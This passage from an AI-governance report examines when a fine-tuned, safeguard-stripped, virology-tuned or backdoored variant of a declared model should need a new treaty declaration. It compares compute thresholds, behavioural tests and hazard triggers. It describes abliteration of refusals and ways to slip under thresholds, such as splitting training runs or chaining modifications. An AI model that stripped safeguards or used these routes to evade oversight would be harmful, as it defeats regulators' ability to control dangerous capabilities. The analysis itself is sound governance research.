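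The 15% figure is more precise than the evidence behind it. It comes from a scaling law for training in general rather than from fine-tuning experiments. Loss is also an average over many kinds of text, so a model can become much better at virology while its loss hardly changes. The paper illustrates this with three families of fine-tuned models, Bloomz, Flan and Minerva (which was tuned on mathematics). Fine-tuning significantly affected their test scores, particularly on narrow tasks, and in every case it took less than 10% of the original compute. In a footnote, Pistillo and Villalobos quote another group's finding that one method drastically improved performance with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

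The proposal still suits its own purpose. A company that spends 15% of a frontier model's training budget on "fine-tuning" is very likely building a better general model. The proposal would also not affect small organisations, since 15% of a run of 10^26 operations is 1.5×10^25 operations, which would cost over $15 million on the paper's estimate. At the end of 2024, fewer than ten developers appeared to have trained any model with more than that amount of compute. But a treaty drafter shouldn't assume that fine-tuning below 15% leaves a model's dangerous capabilities unchanged.

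### SB 1047's 3×10^25 FLOP

SB 1047 set an absolute threshold. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties.

SB 1047 covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so its fine-tuning threshold was at most 30% of the parent's compute, close to the EU's third. But the threshold was fixed, so it wouldn't have grown with the parent's compute. For a parent trained with 10^27 operations, it would be 3%, whereas the EU rule would let an outsider add 3.3×10^26 operations, more than ten times the total compute of the invented parent. If drafters worry about what the strongest models can do, SB 1047's approach seems better, because the EU's ratio gives modifiers of the strongest parents the largest allowance.

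The bill had two weaknesses. As Pistillo and Villalobos read it, fine-tuning counted only if the parent was already a covered model. A developer could have taken a model trained with 9×10^25 operations and fine-tuned it with another 9×10^25 without the result meeting the definition. The cost condition would also have weakened the rule as compute prices fell. With the chip estimate and the price of $2 an hour used for the invented variants, 3×10^25 operations cost about $17 million. If the price fell below about $1.20 an hour, the same run would cost less than $10 million and would no longer produce a new covered model. The bill did let a state agency revise the compute figure from January 2027.

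### Scher and colleagues' thresholds

Scher and colleagues set much lower limits because they want to stop general progress towards superintelligence. Their draft treaty prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A party must report any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP beforehand and obtain approval, and the coalition monitors the run. Runs below 10^22 FLOP are unrestricted. For post-training, the draft lowers the prohibition threshold to 10^23 FLOP, and it counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training.

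The invented parent used 24 times as much computing as the draft allows, so under the treaty it could exist only if its developer had trained it before the treaty took effect. The clause about older models would then bar anyone from adding more than 10^23 FLOP in a run, or about 0.4% of what the parent used. Without that clause, a developer might describe a large new run on the parent as pre-training and claim the higher limit. Any modification large enough to need a new declaration under the EU rule would exceed the 10^23 FLOP limit by a factor of at least 80, so it would be illegal under the draft.

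Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities, so they set the limits low. They also expect developers to get more capability from the same amount of computing as algorithms and data improve, so they let the parties change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect. This matters at least as much for variants as for new models. If methods for tuning a model on virology become ten times as efficient, 10^22 FLOP will achieve what takes 10^23 FLOP today, and developers will be able to add more capability without reporting it unless the threshold is changed.

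### The three variants against the thresholds

The table shows how far each invented variant is below each threshold. The SB 1047 figure is there only for comparison, since the invented parent was too small for that bill to cover.

| Threshold | FLOP for the invented parent | Uplift-tuned variant (1.2×10^21) | Safeguard-stripped variant (1.2×10^19) | Backdoored variant (6×10^18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
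| SB 1047, new covered model | 3×10^25 | 25,000 times below | 2.5 million times below | 5 million times below |
| EU, one third of the parent | 8×10^24 | 6,700 times below | 670,000 times below | 1.3 million times below |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, 15% of the parent | 3.6×10^24 | 3,000 times below | 300,000 times below | 600,000 times below |
| EU fallback, systemic-risk parent of unknown size | 3.3×10^24 | 2,800 times below | 280,000 times below | 560,000 times below |
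| Scher and colleagues, post-training prohibited | 10^23 | 83 times below | 8,300 times below | 17,000 times below |
| Scher and colleagues, report and approval | 10^22 | 8 times below | 830 times below | 1,700 times below |

None of the variants comes close to needing a declaration. The invented figures are illustrative, but changing them would make little difference. The stripped variant would still be below every threshold in the table if it had needed a hundred times as much training.

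### The case for counting compute

Supporters of a compute threshold can reply that it lets the maker of a variant find out before training whether the variant needs a declaration. The maker can calculate the FLOP from the number of parameters and tokens, or from the number of chips and the time it books them for. Nobody can work out beforehand what the variant will be able to do. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but prefers it because providers can estimate it fairly easily and because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number.

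That makes the rule predictable. A company planning a drug-research model can see whether it will need approval, and can budget for the delay or use less data. If the rule depended on the finished model's behaviour, the company might not learn its duties until it had spent the money. A compute threshold also gives states that distrust each other less to argue about, because both can calculate compute from the number of parameters and tokens even if they disagree about whether a variant is dangerous. A party can report the total without handing over its data.

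A threshold also puts the burden of declaring on organisations that can bear it. At $2 per chip-hour, adding a third to the invented parent's training compute would cost about $4.5 million, more than almost any hobbyist or student could afford. Some could afford the roughly $5,600 needed to add 10^22 FLOP, so Scher and colleagues' lower threshold covers more variants but loses some of this advantage.

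The argument is strongest when the aim is to control general capability. Large gains across many fields still tend to require large amounts of training, and a developer turning an old declared model into a much stronger one would probably have to pass 10^22 FLOP. As a rough check, the range in Pistillo and Villalobos's footnote, 0.1% to 1% of the original compute, is 2.4×10^22 to 2.4×10^23 FLOP for the invented parent. The EU and the 15% rules would miss improvements of that size, but Scher and colleagues' draft would require a report for all of them and prohibit the larger ones. A low absolute threshold therefore looks like a reasonable way for a treaty against superintelligence to decide which variants need a new declaration.

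### Cheap changes that no threshold catches

A variant's danger may have little to do with the compute used to fine-tune it. A drafter could set a much lower threshold, but it would have to be about 10^19 FLOP to catch the stripped variant. Anyone who fine-tuned a 200-billion-parameter model on more than about 8 million tokens, only about 80 novels' worth of text, would then have to file a declaration. That would probably include the Danish tax-letter model and a large share of the models that companies fine-tune from listed parents for their own customer service. The backdoored variant, at 6×10^18 FLOP, would still fall below the threshold.

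At that point the threshold would lose its main advantage, because the authorities would receive a huge number of similar-looking reports. The FLOP figure shows how much computation went into training but not whether the data consisted of tax letters or instructions for making a nerve agent.

No threshold covers changes that take no training, such as the step from Fable 5 to Mythos 5. Users can also get more out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computing at this stage can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. They recommend that compute thresholds account for this, but it is hard to see how a declaration made at the time of training could, since users decide later how much computing to spend on each answer.

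Their proposal for distillation is easier to adopt. A distilled model can reach a given ability with much less training, and Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators assume distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. A treaty could multiply the compute of distilled variants by ten before comparing it with the threshold. If the maker of the uplift-tuned variant had used a stronger model's answers as training data, its 1.2×10^21 FLOP would count as 1.2×10^22, just enough to require a report under Scher and colleagues' draft. The adjustment would not affect the other two variants, and inspectors would have to know where the training data came from to apply it.

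### Splitting a run

Developers who know the threshold can also try to stay below it by splitting the training into several runs. They routinely save copies of the weights during training, so they can easily stop a run and start another from the saved copy. A developer could add 8×10^22 FLOP to the invented parent in nine runs of about 9×10^21 each, all below 10^22. At the price assumed above, the nine runs together would cost about $45,000.

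Whether this would be legal under Scher and colleagues' draft depends on what counts as one run. They describe their limit as one on "total training FLOP", which suggests that the compute from successive runs is added together. But both thresholds apply to a training run, which they define as a computational process, so a developer could argue that nine processes are nine runs. If that argument succeeded, a developer could exceed the prohibition threshold of 10^23 FLOP in small steps, just as with the reporting threshold.

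The EU guidelines have the same weakness. They compare "the modification" with the original model and don't say whether successive modifications are added together. A company that used 1.2×10^25 FLOP, half the invented parent's compute, for a single modification would exceed the threshold of 8×10^24, but it could stay below the threshold by splitting the work into two modifications of 6×10^24 each. The Commission would presumably treat two modifications by one company as a single modification if they were plainly parts of one project. It is less clear what the Commission would do if one company made the first modification and published the result, and an unrelated company made the second.

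The answer also depends on which model counts as the original for the second company. If it is the published variant, the permitted amount grows with each step. If three companies in a chain each added just under a third of the compute used for the model they started from, the final model would have used almost (4/3)^3, or about 2.4, times the compute of the declared parent, and none of the three would have become a provider. Few organisations could afford a step of that size today, so this flaw in the drafting poses little danger at present.

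Counting training compute "in the aggregate", as Pistillo and Villalobos put it, would solve most of this problem. A treaty could count all the training added by anyone since the last assessment, and reset the count when assessors examine the new version. Suppose one laboratory adds 6×10^21 FLOP to the parent and publishes the result, and a laboratory in another country then plans to add 5×10^21. The total would be 1.1×10^22, which is above the threshold, so the second laboratory would have to report before it started training.

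That works only if the second laboratory knows what the first one did. A treaty could borrow from the EU's fallback values and presume that a variant with no training record has already used up its allowance. Modifiers would then prefer parent models with good records, and people who publish variants would have a reason to keep records. But harmless users of undocumented models would have to report even a short run. Adding up runs also does little about changes that use little compute. Someone could repeat the stripped variant's 13-minute modification a hundred times in a row, and the total would still be only an eighth of the lowest threshold.

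## A new declaration when behaviour or risk changes

A drafter could base the requirement on a variant's behaviour and risk rather than on how much work went into making it. Whoever made the variant would test it, compare it with the declared parent, and file a new declaration if the two behaved differently enough or if the variant posed more risk.

The main argument for this rule is that a clearance rests on how the parent performed in the assessors' tests. If a variant performs differently, the clearance has lost its basis, whether the change took 13 minutes or three months. The rule also wouldn't go out of date when someone found a cheaper way to train, since it doesn't mention training.

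Under a behavioural rule, developers would also not need a new declaration for changes that leave a model's behaviour the same. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) give the examples of storing the weights in another file format, running them on different chips, and switching to a faster algorithm that produces identical results. They compare the question of whether a modified model is new to the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same one after its owners have replaced every part.

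Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, which published it in October 2025 with five other studies by outside experts. The Centre says the experts' work also informed the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, but those still relied on a share of the original compute to decide when an outsider has made a new model. The study is the fullest attempt so far to explain how a regulator could use a model's behaviour to make that decision, although Pacchiardi and colleagues see no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one.

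### Comparing capability profiles

The method they favour gives each model a capability profile, which is a short list of scores. Testers set the model tasks of known difficulty and work out from its successes and failures how difficult a task it can handle in each area. They do this for the parent and the variant, then calculate the distance between the two lists. Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss two ways to do so:

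- L1 distance = |P1 − V1| + |P2 − V2| + … + |Pn − Vn|
- L∞ distance = the largest single |Pi − Vi|

Here P1 is the parent's score in the first area, V1 is the variant's, and the vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. L1 is the sum of all the differences, and L∞ is the largest one. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the variant counts as new, or at least meets one of the criteria for being new.

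Suppose assessors score the invented parent model in four areas on a scale from 0 to 5, and the treaty's threshold is 0.5. The table also includes the harmless model tuned to write tax letters in Danish.

| Invented model | Language | Reasoning | Biology | Programming | L1 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 | – | – |
| Safeguard-stripped variant | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 |
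| Uplift-tuned variant | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Backdoored variant | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax-letter model | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The tests measure what a model can do, but stripping changes which requests it refuses. The stripped variant therefore has a distance of zero, and the method misses the most common kind of dangerous variant. If the biology test had included questions that the parent refused, the variant's score would have gone up.

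It catches the uplift-tuned variant, but only because the invented profile includes a biology score. Pacchiardi and colleagues would use four broad cognitive domains, taken from a companion study, and a month of training on virology might barely affect any of them. They say profiles suit a regulator who wants to detect broad changes, not one worried about a model improving at a few specific tasks. They think broad changes matter more under the AI Act because it regulates these models for being general-purpose. Specific improvements matter more for a weapons treaty, so its drafters would need to add a score for every hazardous field.

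Both distances also count a fall in a score the same as a rise. The tax-letter model is new under L1, although no score moved by more than 0.2 and three of the four went down. A developer who removed a model's knowledge of pathogens might likewise have to declare the safer version. A treaty could count only the increases, which would reduce the tax-letter model's distance to 0.2 and leave the uplift-tuned variant's at 0.7.

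Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 because it takes every capability into account and because successive changes add up. The second reason matters when a developer changes a model in small steps. Suppose a laboratory raises the parent's biology score from 3.0 to 4.0 in ten steps of 0.1. If inspectors compare each version with the one before it, the distance is always 0.1 and never reaches the threshold. The distance from the declared parent, however, reaches the threshold of 0.5 at the fifth step and 1.0 at the tenth. A treaty should therefore require comparison with the declared parent, whichever distance measure it uses.

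In that example L1 and L∞ give the same answer, since only one score changes. But if a laboratory raised all four scores by 0.2, one after another, the final model would be at an L1 distance of 0.8 from the parent and an L∞ distance of 0.2. L1 would also make long chains of modifiers easier to track. If each modifier recorded the L1 distance from the model it started with, a treaty body could add up the records without retesting the whole chain. The sum equals the distance from the parent as long as no step undoes an earlier one, and otherwise overstates it.

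Pacchiardi and colleagues don't propose a number for the threshold. They call it mostly a policy choice, which should draw on data about how many altered models would count as new at each threshold. A lower threshold catches smaller changes and produces more declarations, and the mathematics doesn't determine how many are too many.

### Comparing answers one by one

Two models can have identical scores and still answer differently. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore describe a second measure, Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA), which Goel and colleagues introduced in an earlier paper. Testers give both models the same multiple-choice questions, record the probability that each model assigns to each option, and calculate how far they agree beyond what chance would produce:

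CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Testers calculate the observed agreement by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option, adding up the products for each question, and averaging over the questions. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies as these two would reach. If p and q are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer, and every question has k options, the expected agreement is p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) / (k − 1). The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both make the same mistake.

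Suppose the parent and a variant each answer ten four-option questions, always with complete certainty. The parent gets the last two wrong and the variant gets the first two wrong. Both score 80%, so comparing their totals shows no change, but they agree on only six questions. The expected agreement between two unrelated models with these scores is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 0.653, which is slightly higher than the 0.6 observed. This gives a CAPA of (0.6 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about −0.15. A variant that repeated all the parent's answers would have a CAPA of 1.

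A score of 1 on this scale requires certainty as well as agreement. Suppose the parent gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 on every question and divides the rest equally among the three wrong ones. Its observed agreement with an exact copy is then 0.653, the same as the expected agreement, so the copy scores 0. A treaty therefore couldn't class every variant that scores below a fixed threshold, such as 0.9, as new. It would have to compare the variant's score with the parent's score against itself.

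CAPA also works best when testers can see the models' probabilities. Another version uses only the final answers, but Goel and colleagues found it less useful for predicting how models would behave in later use.

CAPA's result depends heavily on the choice of questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this a weakness, because testers would need an impractically large collection to represent everything a general-purpose model does. For an arms-control treaty it looks more like an advantage, because the parties could use a few hundred questions on virology and a few hundred on hacking, and ignore changes in everything else. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that answer-by-answer measures can be used in this way to look for changes in specific domains.

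Multiple-choice questions are still a poor measure of refusals. Pacchiardi and colleagues remark that a system's propensities, and hence its risk, may change while its capabilities stay the same, and they suggest adding a propensity profile to the capability profile. They leave the details to future work. In a simple version, testers would send the model 200 dangerous requests and record the share it answers. If the parent answers 3% and the stripped variant 95%, the change is obvious even though all four capability scores are the same. This test would still not distinguish the backdoored variant from its parent.

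A drafter would also have to specify whether testers should look only at a model's weights or test the product as customers receive it. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 would count as one model in the first case, but probably as two in the second. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't regard new prompts or tools as changes to the model itself, but they leave open how far a regulator should consider the software around it.

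### A compute threshold with a risk check

Lawyers have tried to assess risk with less measurement. In *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025), a peer-reviewed article on the AI Act, Hacker and Holweg argue that a modification is substantial if it substantially increases at least one relevant risk. Their examples include discrimination, false statements, and biochemical and nuclear dangers.

Hacker and Holweg consider two simple rules and reject both. Under the first, a regulator would presume that any fine-tuning is substantial until tests show that the risk hasn't materially changed. They think this fits the Act's logic but puts a considerable burden on modifiers, who may lack the skills or staff for such tests. Under the second, a regulator would presume that small modifications are insubstantial, as the EU's one-third rule does. This is clear and easy to apply, but it doesn't cover small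 modifications that are dangerous.

They also point out that if only original providers had duties, an organisation could fine-tune a systemic-risk model on hate speech and nobody would have to assess the result, since the original provider didn't make the change.

Their own proposal, the "compute and consequence scanning" test, combines the two. A modifier becomes a provider if it exceeds the one-third threshold. Below the threshold, it must still carry out a consequence scan, and it becomes a provider if the scan reveals major risks. The scan comes from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which a team lists the ways a product could fail and ranks them by severity, likelihood and how easily someone would notice them. It mostly involves thinking about the data and the purpose, so it costs far less than a full set of tests.

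Some of the examples involve no training. A company can connect a model to documents that the model consults before answering. If the documents are an ordinary corporate archive, the scan finds nothing serious and the company has no new duties, but the scan probably finds a major risk if they come from a nuclear regulator.

Hacker and Holweg also conclude that removing refusals by altering the weights typically counts as a substantial change, however little compute it takes. Under their test, the graduate student who removes the invented parent's refusals would probably become a provider. The maker of the uplift-tuned variant probably would too, because a scan would show that the training data was about virology.

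They separate two levels of duty. A modifier would take on basic duties, such as documentation, if the change increased any risk relevant to the Act. The heavier safety duties would apply only if the change affected systemic risk. A treaty could likewise require a short notice for most risky variants and a full assessment for those that made mass-casualty weapons easier to build.

The paper proposing this test notes that even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly, and gives this as a reason to scan every modification. But a scan is least likely to find the effects nobody expects, a weakness the paper partly acknowledges. It should work well for a company that knows it is training on virology data, and less well when the data looks harmless. It can't do much about a saboteur, who would leave the backdoor off the list.

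### "Substantial modification" in the AI Act

The AI Act already has a rule of this type for high-risk AI systems, which include tools for recruitment and credit scoring. The provider must have such a system assessed for conformity with the Act. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in that first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. The system then counts as new and needs a fresh assessment. A recital in the Act gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

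The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn while people use them. Changes to these systems don't count as substantial if the provider set them out in advance and the assessment took them into account. For example, a company might plan to retrain a recruitment tool every month on new applications and document how its performance could shift. It could then make those updates without a new assessment, but would need one if it started using the tool to set salaries.

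The exception would be useful in a treaty. The developer of the hypothetical parent model could submit a plan for a year of routine updates, and assessors could clear the plan along with the model. Honest developers would then not have to file a new declaration every month, and inspectors could concentrate on changes outside the plan.

Pacchiardi and colleagues found two obstacles to borrowing the definition for general-purpose models. The first is that these models have no intended purpose, so the half of the test about a change of purpose can't be applied to them. A treaty could perhaps use the terms of the clearance instead. If the parties had cleared a model only for vetted cyberdefenders, offering it to the public would be a change of purpose.

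The other obstacle, which is harder to overcome, is that assessors would have to know how far a given amount of fine-tuning could shift the model's behaviour before they could clear future changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can put an upper limit on that shift, and they doubt anyone will develop one soon, because the effect of further training depends on data nobody has seen yet. This is another reason for a clearance to cover only the changes that assessors have tried.

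### California's "substantially modified version"

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, became law a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047 and uses a similar phrase. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report covers basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

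The law never defines "substantially modified". It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to need a report, so each in effect writes its own definition. Smaller frontier developers must also report modified versions but don't have to explain how they identify them.

This freedom has some limits. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, so it can't quietly loosen the definition just before a launch. But if the definition was vague from the start, it is hard to show that the developer has broken it.

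The legislature doesn't seem to have planned to fill the gap later. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether developers can tell before training if a definition applies to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. A treaty's definition of a new variant would need to meet both tests, and a definition that each developer writes for itself is unlikely to meet the second.

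SB 53 also doesn't cover most people who modify models. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model and used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to do so. The total includes any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer applies to an earlier model. But a student who removes the safeguards from a published frontier model has used almost no compute and doesn't appear to be a frontier developer. The rule on modified versions applies only when a model is deployed, which means made available to a third party, so it doesn't cover a model that its developer uses only internally. Large developers must, however, send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

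### What developers' own policies add

Because of SB 53, a working definition of substantial modification should be sought in the large developers' frameworks. Anthropic explains in a post that its Frontier Compliance Framework is its framework under SB 53, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. In the same post, Anthropic also calls for a federal law under which developers would update a model's system card "if models are substantially modified". It doesn't specify there how large a modification would have to be to count, so the federal proposal, as described in the post, has the same gap as California's law.

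In its voluntary commitments, Anthropic says that it thoroughly tests "new models" before releasing them. In its scaling policy, it promises Risk Reports on the safety profile of its models at the time of publication. The tests and reports would help a treaty body, but neither commitment makes clear whether a fine-tuned version of a tested model counts as new.

OpenAI has a similar pair of documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. When OpenAI published it in May 2026, the company said that its Preparedness Framework, which includes internal practices beyond current legal requirements, remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Google DeepMind would also have to publish a criterion if it has trained a model using more than 10^26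 operations, because SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies and Google's is far above the limit.

An early dispute shows that the developers' own rules don't prevent disagreement. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and its chief executive said that it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that the release violated SB 53. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. In this case the company had itself placed the new model in a higher risk category. If a developer decided that a modified model needed no new rating, outsiders would find it harder even to notice.

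### What testing would cost

Judging variants by behaviour is expensive compared with making them. The stripped variant in the invented example costs about $7 to make. At an assumed $50,000, a full assessment would cost about 7,000 times as much. Assessing all 8,608 uncensored models in Sokhansanj's collection would cost about $430 million. A hobbyist couldn't pay $50,000 to have a variant assessed, and a treaty body would have better uses for $430 million.

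Pacchiardi and colleagues expect the comparison to be "moderately burdensome", which may be fair for a company with its own testing staff. Williams and colleagues discuss targeted duties for modifiers, including testing for new dangerous capabilities so that further safeguards can be added where necessary. A consequence scan could flag the variants that need full tests, so that modifiers would not have to fully test every one.

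Regulators could also infer a change in behaviour from properties of the modification that are easier to measure. Pacchiardi and colleagues list its cost, the compute used, the amount and variety of data, and the strength of the change, such as how many weights it affected. They propose experiments to test which of these predict a shift in the capability profile. For quantisation, researchers would take several models, store their weights at 8, 6 and 4 bits, and measure how much each profile changed. If the number of bits reliably predicted the shift, a regulator could set a threshold in bits and skip the capability tests.

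They warn that the results would differ between methods, because some forms of fine-tuning achieve the same change with much less compute than others. They also note that adding a skill to a model is much harder than removing one, so a regulator would have to know what the modifier was trying to do. They believe a few popular methods account for most altered models, which would make the research manageable. The research would help most with ordinary modifiers, because a state that wanted to hide a weapons model could choose a method nobody had studied.

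### Disputes over the results

Even honest testers would sometimes disagree, since scores vary by chance. Suppose each of the four scores in the invented profile has a standard error of 0.1, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. If assessors tested the unchanged parent twice, the L1 distance between the results would average about 0.45, because L1 adds the absolute differences and so they can't cancel out. In roughly a third of such retests, the parent would exceed the threshold of 0.5 and count as a new model. With L∞, this would almost never happen. The parties could keep L1 and halve the standard errors, but they would need about four times as many test questions.

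States also have strategic reasons to disagree about which tests to use. A government that wants to keep inspectors away from a variant will prefer tests on which fine-tuning hasn't changed the scores, while a rival that wants access to the laboratory will prefer tests that show a change. The parties could agree on the questions and scoring in advance, but developers could train on published questions, and if a treaty body kept the questions secret, a government that lost a ruling might not believe it.

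It would help if every party kept an unaltered copy of each declared parent, so that a treaty body could run new tests on both the parent and the variant rather than rely on scores from the year of the declaration. Hacker and Holweg recommend something similar to establish who is to blame for a harmful answer. If the modified model produces the answer and the original doesn't under the same test, the fault probably lies with the modification. The parties would have to guard the old copies as carefully as the new ones.

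### Judging a variant before it exists

Testers can't measure a variant until it exists. Under a behavioural rule, a laboratory may learn that the biology score has risen by 0.7 only when the weights are already on its servers, where a spy could steal them. SB 53 allows for this by setting its deadline at deployment. That deadline suits a company with a product to launch, but not a military laboratory that never intends to release anything.

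A consequence scan avoids part of the problem, since the modifier can do it while planning the work. A laboratory planning to train a model on unpublished virology results has reason to expect the model's capabilities to change, and a treaty could require it to notify the other parties before training starts. The tests would follow once the variant existed.

Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways nobody expects. A drug company might, for example, improve its model's knowledge of toxins by accident. Only tests on the finished model can reveal such changes, so the treaty should require those tests before the modifier gives the weights to anyone else, while a bad result can still stop the release.

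## A declaration for every hazardous variant, whatever its size

Most people who strip a model's safeguards know what they have done without running a test. The graduate student in the invented example removed the parent model's refusals on purpose, and whoever tuned a copy on virology chose the data. A treaty could base the duty to declare on that knowledge. Anyone who altered a declared model to remove its safeguards, raise its capability in a listed hazardous field or hide a trigger in it would have to declare the result, however little training they used.

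The rule would also apply to changes that involve no training. Abliteration, a standard method for making "uncensored" models, finds the pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanies refusals and deletes it from the weights. A modifier couldn't avoid the rule by arguing that deletion isn't training and adds no FLOP to any total, or by splitting a run into nine parts. The rule would also cover the step from Fable 5 to Mythos 5.

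The main argument for the rule is that each of these three changes undermines the evidence behind the parent's clearance, whereas tuning a model to write tax letters in Danish normally doesn't. Modifiers would also know before they started whether they had to declare, which they couldn't know under a purely behavioural rule. And if inspectors found an undeclared variant that a laboratory had tuned on virology, the parties could establish a violation without first agreeing on how dangerous the variant was.

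Some evidence suggests that a stripped variant also differs from its parent in ways its maker didn't plan. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), a draft paper, compares models stripped by abliteration with the originals on a betting task. The altered models bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in Google's Gemma family and 7.4 in Alibaba's Qwen family. The Gemma models became less confident, while the Qwen models became more confident. These changes aren't dangerous in themselves, but assessors who have tested one stripped copy shouldn't assume that others will behave the same way.

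### Choosing which modifiers to regulate

Williams and colleagues list criteria that a regulator could use to identify which modifiers matter. Ideally, a criterion would be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, hard to game and not too inclusive, but none of the five below meets all four conditions.

| Criterion | Example | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the modifier | Revenue or number of employees above a set figure | Targets those with the most resources; fairly easy to measure | Poor proxy for risk; arbitrary threshold |
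| Cost of the change | Above a set sum, or a set share of the original developer's costs | Fairly easy to measure | Misses cheap changes; modifiers can stop just below the threshold |
| Compute used for the change | Above a set figure, or a set share of the original compute | Probably targets those with the most resources; fairly easy to measure | Misses changes that need little compute; modifiers can stop early or restructure the run |
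| Type of change | Whether the modifier altered safety features | Fairly good proxy for some risks; fairly easy to measure | Ignores the extent of the change; may be too strict; new techniques can make it obsolete |
| Type of training data | Whether the data concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials | Targets fine-tuning that is more likely to raise some risks | Misses changes made without fine-tuning; hard to separate from general biology |

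The first three criteria mostly measure how rich or ambitious the modifier is. A rule based on size would cover a large bank's model for tax letters and exempt the student. Only the last two criteria concern what the change does, so a hazard trigger has to rely on them despite their weaknesses.

A rule that names the result rather than the technique is less likely to become obsolete. If the treaty mentioned only fine-tuning, people would switch to abliteration, the kind of shift Williams and colleagues warn about. The wording "removing refusals by any means" would still cover a method invented next year. Williams and colleagues rate the type of change as fairly easy to measure, which seems right for the modifier, who knows what was done, but too generous for an outsider who has only the finished file.

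Williams and colleagues' own proposal would give a modifier duties only if the original model was already regulated. The duties would then apply to anyone who significantly altered its safeguards, "either intentionally or knowingly", or who had other reasons to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk. Those reasons might include a warning from the original developer, much better results on tasks in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute. For compute, they suggest starting as high as 10% of the threshold that applies to original developers. Under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, that would be 10^24 FLOP, over 800 times what the invented uplift-tuned variant used. That variant's compute would therefore not bring it under the rule, and its virology results would have to.

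A modifier covered by the proposal would register the model, the changes and the intended use. They would then have to show that the changes don't raise the risk to an unacceptable level, or that measures such as new safeguards or a restricted environment keep the risk acceptable. In a treaty, the registration would be the declaration and the second step would lead to clearance.

Williams and colleagues want governments to watch first for harm from modified models, and to impose these duties on modifiers only if guidance and duties on original developers prove insufficient. They found surprisingly few verifiable cases of such harm. Waiting is reasonable for most harms, but less so for biological weapons, where the first clear case could be a catastrophe. States also amend treaties slowly. The treaty should therefore probably include a narrow duty to declare from the start, even if the parties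 leave the heavier duties for later.

### How many variants would need a declaration

A duty to declare every variant, hazardous or not, would overwhelm a treaty body. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found about 191,000 recorded links between a parent and a fine-tuned variant. One model they describe, from IBM's Granite family, has 146 derivatives over five generations. Of the 18 made directly from it, 5 are fine-tuned and 13 are quantised. A rule that applied regardless of hazard would require 146 declarations for this one model's derivatives.

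By March 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 2 million public models, according to Hugging Face (2026). More than 113,000 of them were derivatives of Qwen, or more than 200,000 counting every model with a Qwen tag. Hugging Face's August report, quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448 derivatives, with roughly 180 to 210 added a day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, as Fortune (2026) reported the same month. Growth over those five months explains some of the spread, but most of it probably comes from different definitions of a derivative. The OECD can't tell from the Hugging Face data it collects whether one model derives from another, and warns in its notes, *Hugging Face*, that it may count some models twice.

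Far fewer variants would meet a hazard trigger. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, compiled by 10a Labs, reports 3,471 original safeguard-stripped models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026, under 0.2% of the 2 million public models. It is fairer to compare them with the 191,000 fine-tuning links counted by Laufer and colleagues, which gives 1.8%, or 4.5% with Sokhansanj's higher count of 8,608. These percentages are rough because Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot in 2025 and could count only the links that modifiers had recorded.

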